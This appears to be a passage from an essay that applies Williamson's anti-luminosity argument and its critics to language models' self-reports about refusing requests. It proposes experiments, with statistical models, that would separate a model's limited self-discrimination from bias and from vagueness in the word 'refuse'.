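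De Florio and Fano call their conclusion modest. They claim only that this kind of argument can't disprove luminosity in science, not that luminosity holds there. Letting the majority of a model's self-reports set the true label creates a serious problem. A model that predicted refusal too often would be right by definition, so the researcher could never discover a threshold shift. Stating the margin works better, but it helps the researcher more than the model. A researcher who has measured σ can attach a margin to the model's "yes", but the model's own answer doesn't include one.

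### When the state and the belief can't come apart

Weatherson and Berker object instead that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold may be too closely connected for the belief to be false. Weatherson imagines a Mr Davis, in whom a single brain state is both the feeling and the belief. When the feeling stops, the belief stops too, so he never falsely believes that he feels cold. Weatherson sees no reason to require, as the margin premise would, that "I feel cold" be true in all similar cases, including those in which Mr Davis no longer believes it.

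This exception covers few states. Weatherson accepts that Williamson's argument works for states that are not connected to beliefs in this way, such as knowing where to buy the best Guinness. Most of the states in self-report experiments are probably of this kind. For example, a model's prediction about whether it will refuse can differ from its tendency to refuse, as it did in Gondil's study. The exception may cover a model's leaning towards "yes" on the question it is answering, because a "yes" could hardly misreport that leaning.

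Berker needs only a weaker connection, which is that someone who has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold believes that she does only if she does. Berker argues that Williamson can't just assume there is no such connection, since that is close to what his argument is supposed to prove. But Goldstein and Waxman note that readers have found a second argument in Williamson's book, which uses degrees of confidence instead of all-or-nothing belief. On this version, she doesn't know that she feels cold if there is a very similar case in which she doesn't feel cold but is almost as confident that she does, even if her confidence there falls just short of belief.

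Berker's counterexample measures the feeling of cold in imaginary units called freezons, which fall from +50 at dawn to −50 at noon. The person's confidence that she feels cold falls in step, from 1 to 0. Suppose belief requires a confidence above 0.8 and feeling cold means more than 30 freezons. Her belief then ends exactly when the feeling does, and her beliefs seem as reliable as they could be. Yet under the confidence version, she doesn't know that she feels cold just before the change, because her confidence doesn't drop suddenly at that moment. Berker objects that this requirement is too strict, since we rightly call some warning lights reliable even though no real one changes colour instantaneously.

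Srinivasan replies that confidence which falls in proportion to the feeling is a poor standard of reliability. Henry watches a glass fill, and his confidence that it is at least half full always equals the fraction filled. He is therefore 20% confident when the glass is only a fifth full, which is poor judgement. Henrietta watches a glass drain and judges much better. Her confidence that it is at least half empty stays near zero until just before the halfway point, then rises steeply, reaching 80%, her threshold for belief, exactly at halfway. But a moment earlier she was 79% confident of something false and might have acted on it. Srinivasan thinks this undermines Henrietta's claim to know, even though all her beliefs are true. A sudden jump from 0% to 80% would solve the problem, but human confidence is unlikely to behave that way.

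A researcher can look for such a jump in a language model by plotting its log-odds of "yes" over "no", a rough measure of confidence, against x. A model like Henrietta would make no errors in its yes-or-no answers, but its log-odds would change smoothly across the boundary. That would support the empirical part of the confidence version. It would not show whether being 79% confident of a falsehood in a neighbouring case destroys knowledge, which Berker and Srinivasan disagree about.

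*Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (2025) argues that Srinivasan's appeal to confidence allows a constitutive connection between confidence and belief, which offers a way to resist the argument when the state in question is a belief. Tests that ask a model what it believes may therefore need different treatment from tests about refusal.

### What other results would mean

If a model made no errors in 149 reports on each side of the boundary, at a log-odds distance of 0.1 (refusal rates of 52.5% and 47.5%), the researcher could exclude error rates of 2% or more, which would put σ below about 0.05. The experiment would be large, because establishing the true label of each request would take about 1,500 responses. The result would be strong evidence that the model lacks the coarse disposition that Srinivasan attributes to people, unless the model had another source of information. It would not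 refute the principle, because Srinivasan accepts that there could be creatures with luminous states and argues only that we are not among them.

A model with a threshold shift of b = 2σ makes nearly all its errors on one side of the boundary. It says yes to only about 2% of cases at the boundary and misses most of the cases between 0 and b, so it often fails to report a state that it is in. That would count against luminosity, but the cause would be bias as well as limited discrimination. Its "yes" reports are nearly always true and leave a margin for error, so they have a better claim to be knowledge than those of an unbiased model with the same σ. Its "no" reports have a weaker claim, because they are often false just on the yes side of the boundary. Qwen3-235B's reports of injected thoughts may follow this pattern.

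A flat curve would not support the premise about similar cases, at least on the scale the researcher measured. Whether the model's reports could still be knowledge would depend on how we treat lapses. Berker describes a refined safety rule that ignores false beliefs with a very different basis. If lapses are guesses, their basis differs from that of proper readings, and the model's other reports could still be knowledge, even close to the boundary. But if lapses and readings come from the same process, a lapse rate of 10% might undermine all the reports, including those about the clearest cases.

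The reports might also be correct near the boundary but fragile. Suppose a model correctly answers a question about 95 of 100 borderline requests, but only 60 when the researcher rephrases the question. Many of the original answers were then true but fragile. This pattern is the closest an experiment can come to the principle's claim about true reports, and a single round of questions would miss it. A philosopher who thinks knowledge must be safe would probably deny that the fragile answers were knowledge. Someone who thinks a true belief from a method with 95% accuracy counts as knowledge could accept the same data and disagree.

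### An imprecise reading or an imprecise word?

A model could also have a perfectly accurate reading of its own tendencies and still make errors near the boundary, because a word in the question, such as "refuse", is imprecise. "Refuse" may or may not cover a partial answer, and it is unclear how often a model must decline a request before "I would refuse this" is true. The blog post *Luminosity and Infallibility* describes this kind of hesitation in people. Someone who feels slightly chilly is sure of feeling cold on one precise meaning of "cold" and sure of not feeling cold on another, which is different from being 50% confident of feeling cold.

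Srinivasan's argument applies even when terms are precisely defined. We could stipulate that a person is in a certain state if they experience at least 100 units of some feeling. Someone who experiences exactly 100 and believes they are in that state would still be disposed to believe it at 99. Srinivasan also notes that telling two things apart is different from classifying them, since a person can hear that French and German sound different without knowing which is which.

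The two kinds of imprecision produce the same curve. Let ω be the spread of the word's cut-off, which may vary with the topic, the wording or the earlier conversation. If the cut-off varies independently of the reading and both follow bell curves, then without lapses

P(yes at x) = Φ((x − b)/√(σ² + ω²))

A total spread of 1 could come from σ = 1 and ω = 0, from σ = 0 and ω = 1, or from σ = 0.8 and ω = 0.6. Collecting more reports of the same kind would never distinguish these possibilities.

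The difference matters because only σ concerns the model's access to its own state. Williamson's theory of vagueness complicates this a little. As Berker explains, it holds that even a vague word has a sharp cut-off, but that we can't know where it is. On that view, imprecise use of a word also involves ignorance, but about the word.

To measure ω, the researcher can state the facts, so that the model needs no self-knowledge and only has to apply the word "refuses": "A model refused this request in 11 of 20 conversations. Would you say that it refuses this request?" The range of counts over which the model's answers change from no to yes then reflects the spread of the cut-off. The researcher should vary the topic and wording as much as in the main experiment, and convert the counts to the scale used for x.

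Asking the model which of two requests it is more likely to refuse removes the cut-off, so the answers measure σ, provided the model applies the word in the same way to both requests. If errors in the readings are independent, the model will choose correctly with probability Φ(Δ/(σ√2)), where Δ is the difference between the two distances. For Δ = 1, this is 76% if σ = 1, 81% if σ = 0.8 and 100% if σ = 0. Telling 76% from 81% would take about 500 independent comparisons.

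Another way to remove the cut-off is to use a fixed benchmark. In an example from Baltag and van Benthem, a short-sighted Mr Magoo can't distinguish trees whose heights differ by 25 inches or less, but he can learn that a 666-inch tree is not 639 inches tall by comparing its photograph with one of a 639-inch tree. Similarly, the researcher could show the model a request, tell it that it refuses that request half the time, and ask whether it would refuse a new request more often. If the curve is steeper than with the ordinary question, part of the original spread probably came from the word.

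The separate estimates also predict the total spread in answers to the ordinary yes-or-no question. If the stated counts give ω = 0.6 and the comparisons give σ = 0.8, that spread should be about 1. A much larger spread would suggest that the question adds another source of error, or that the model applies the word less consistently to itself than to the cases described to it.
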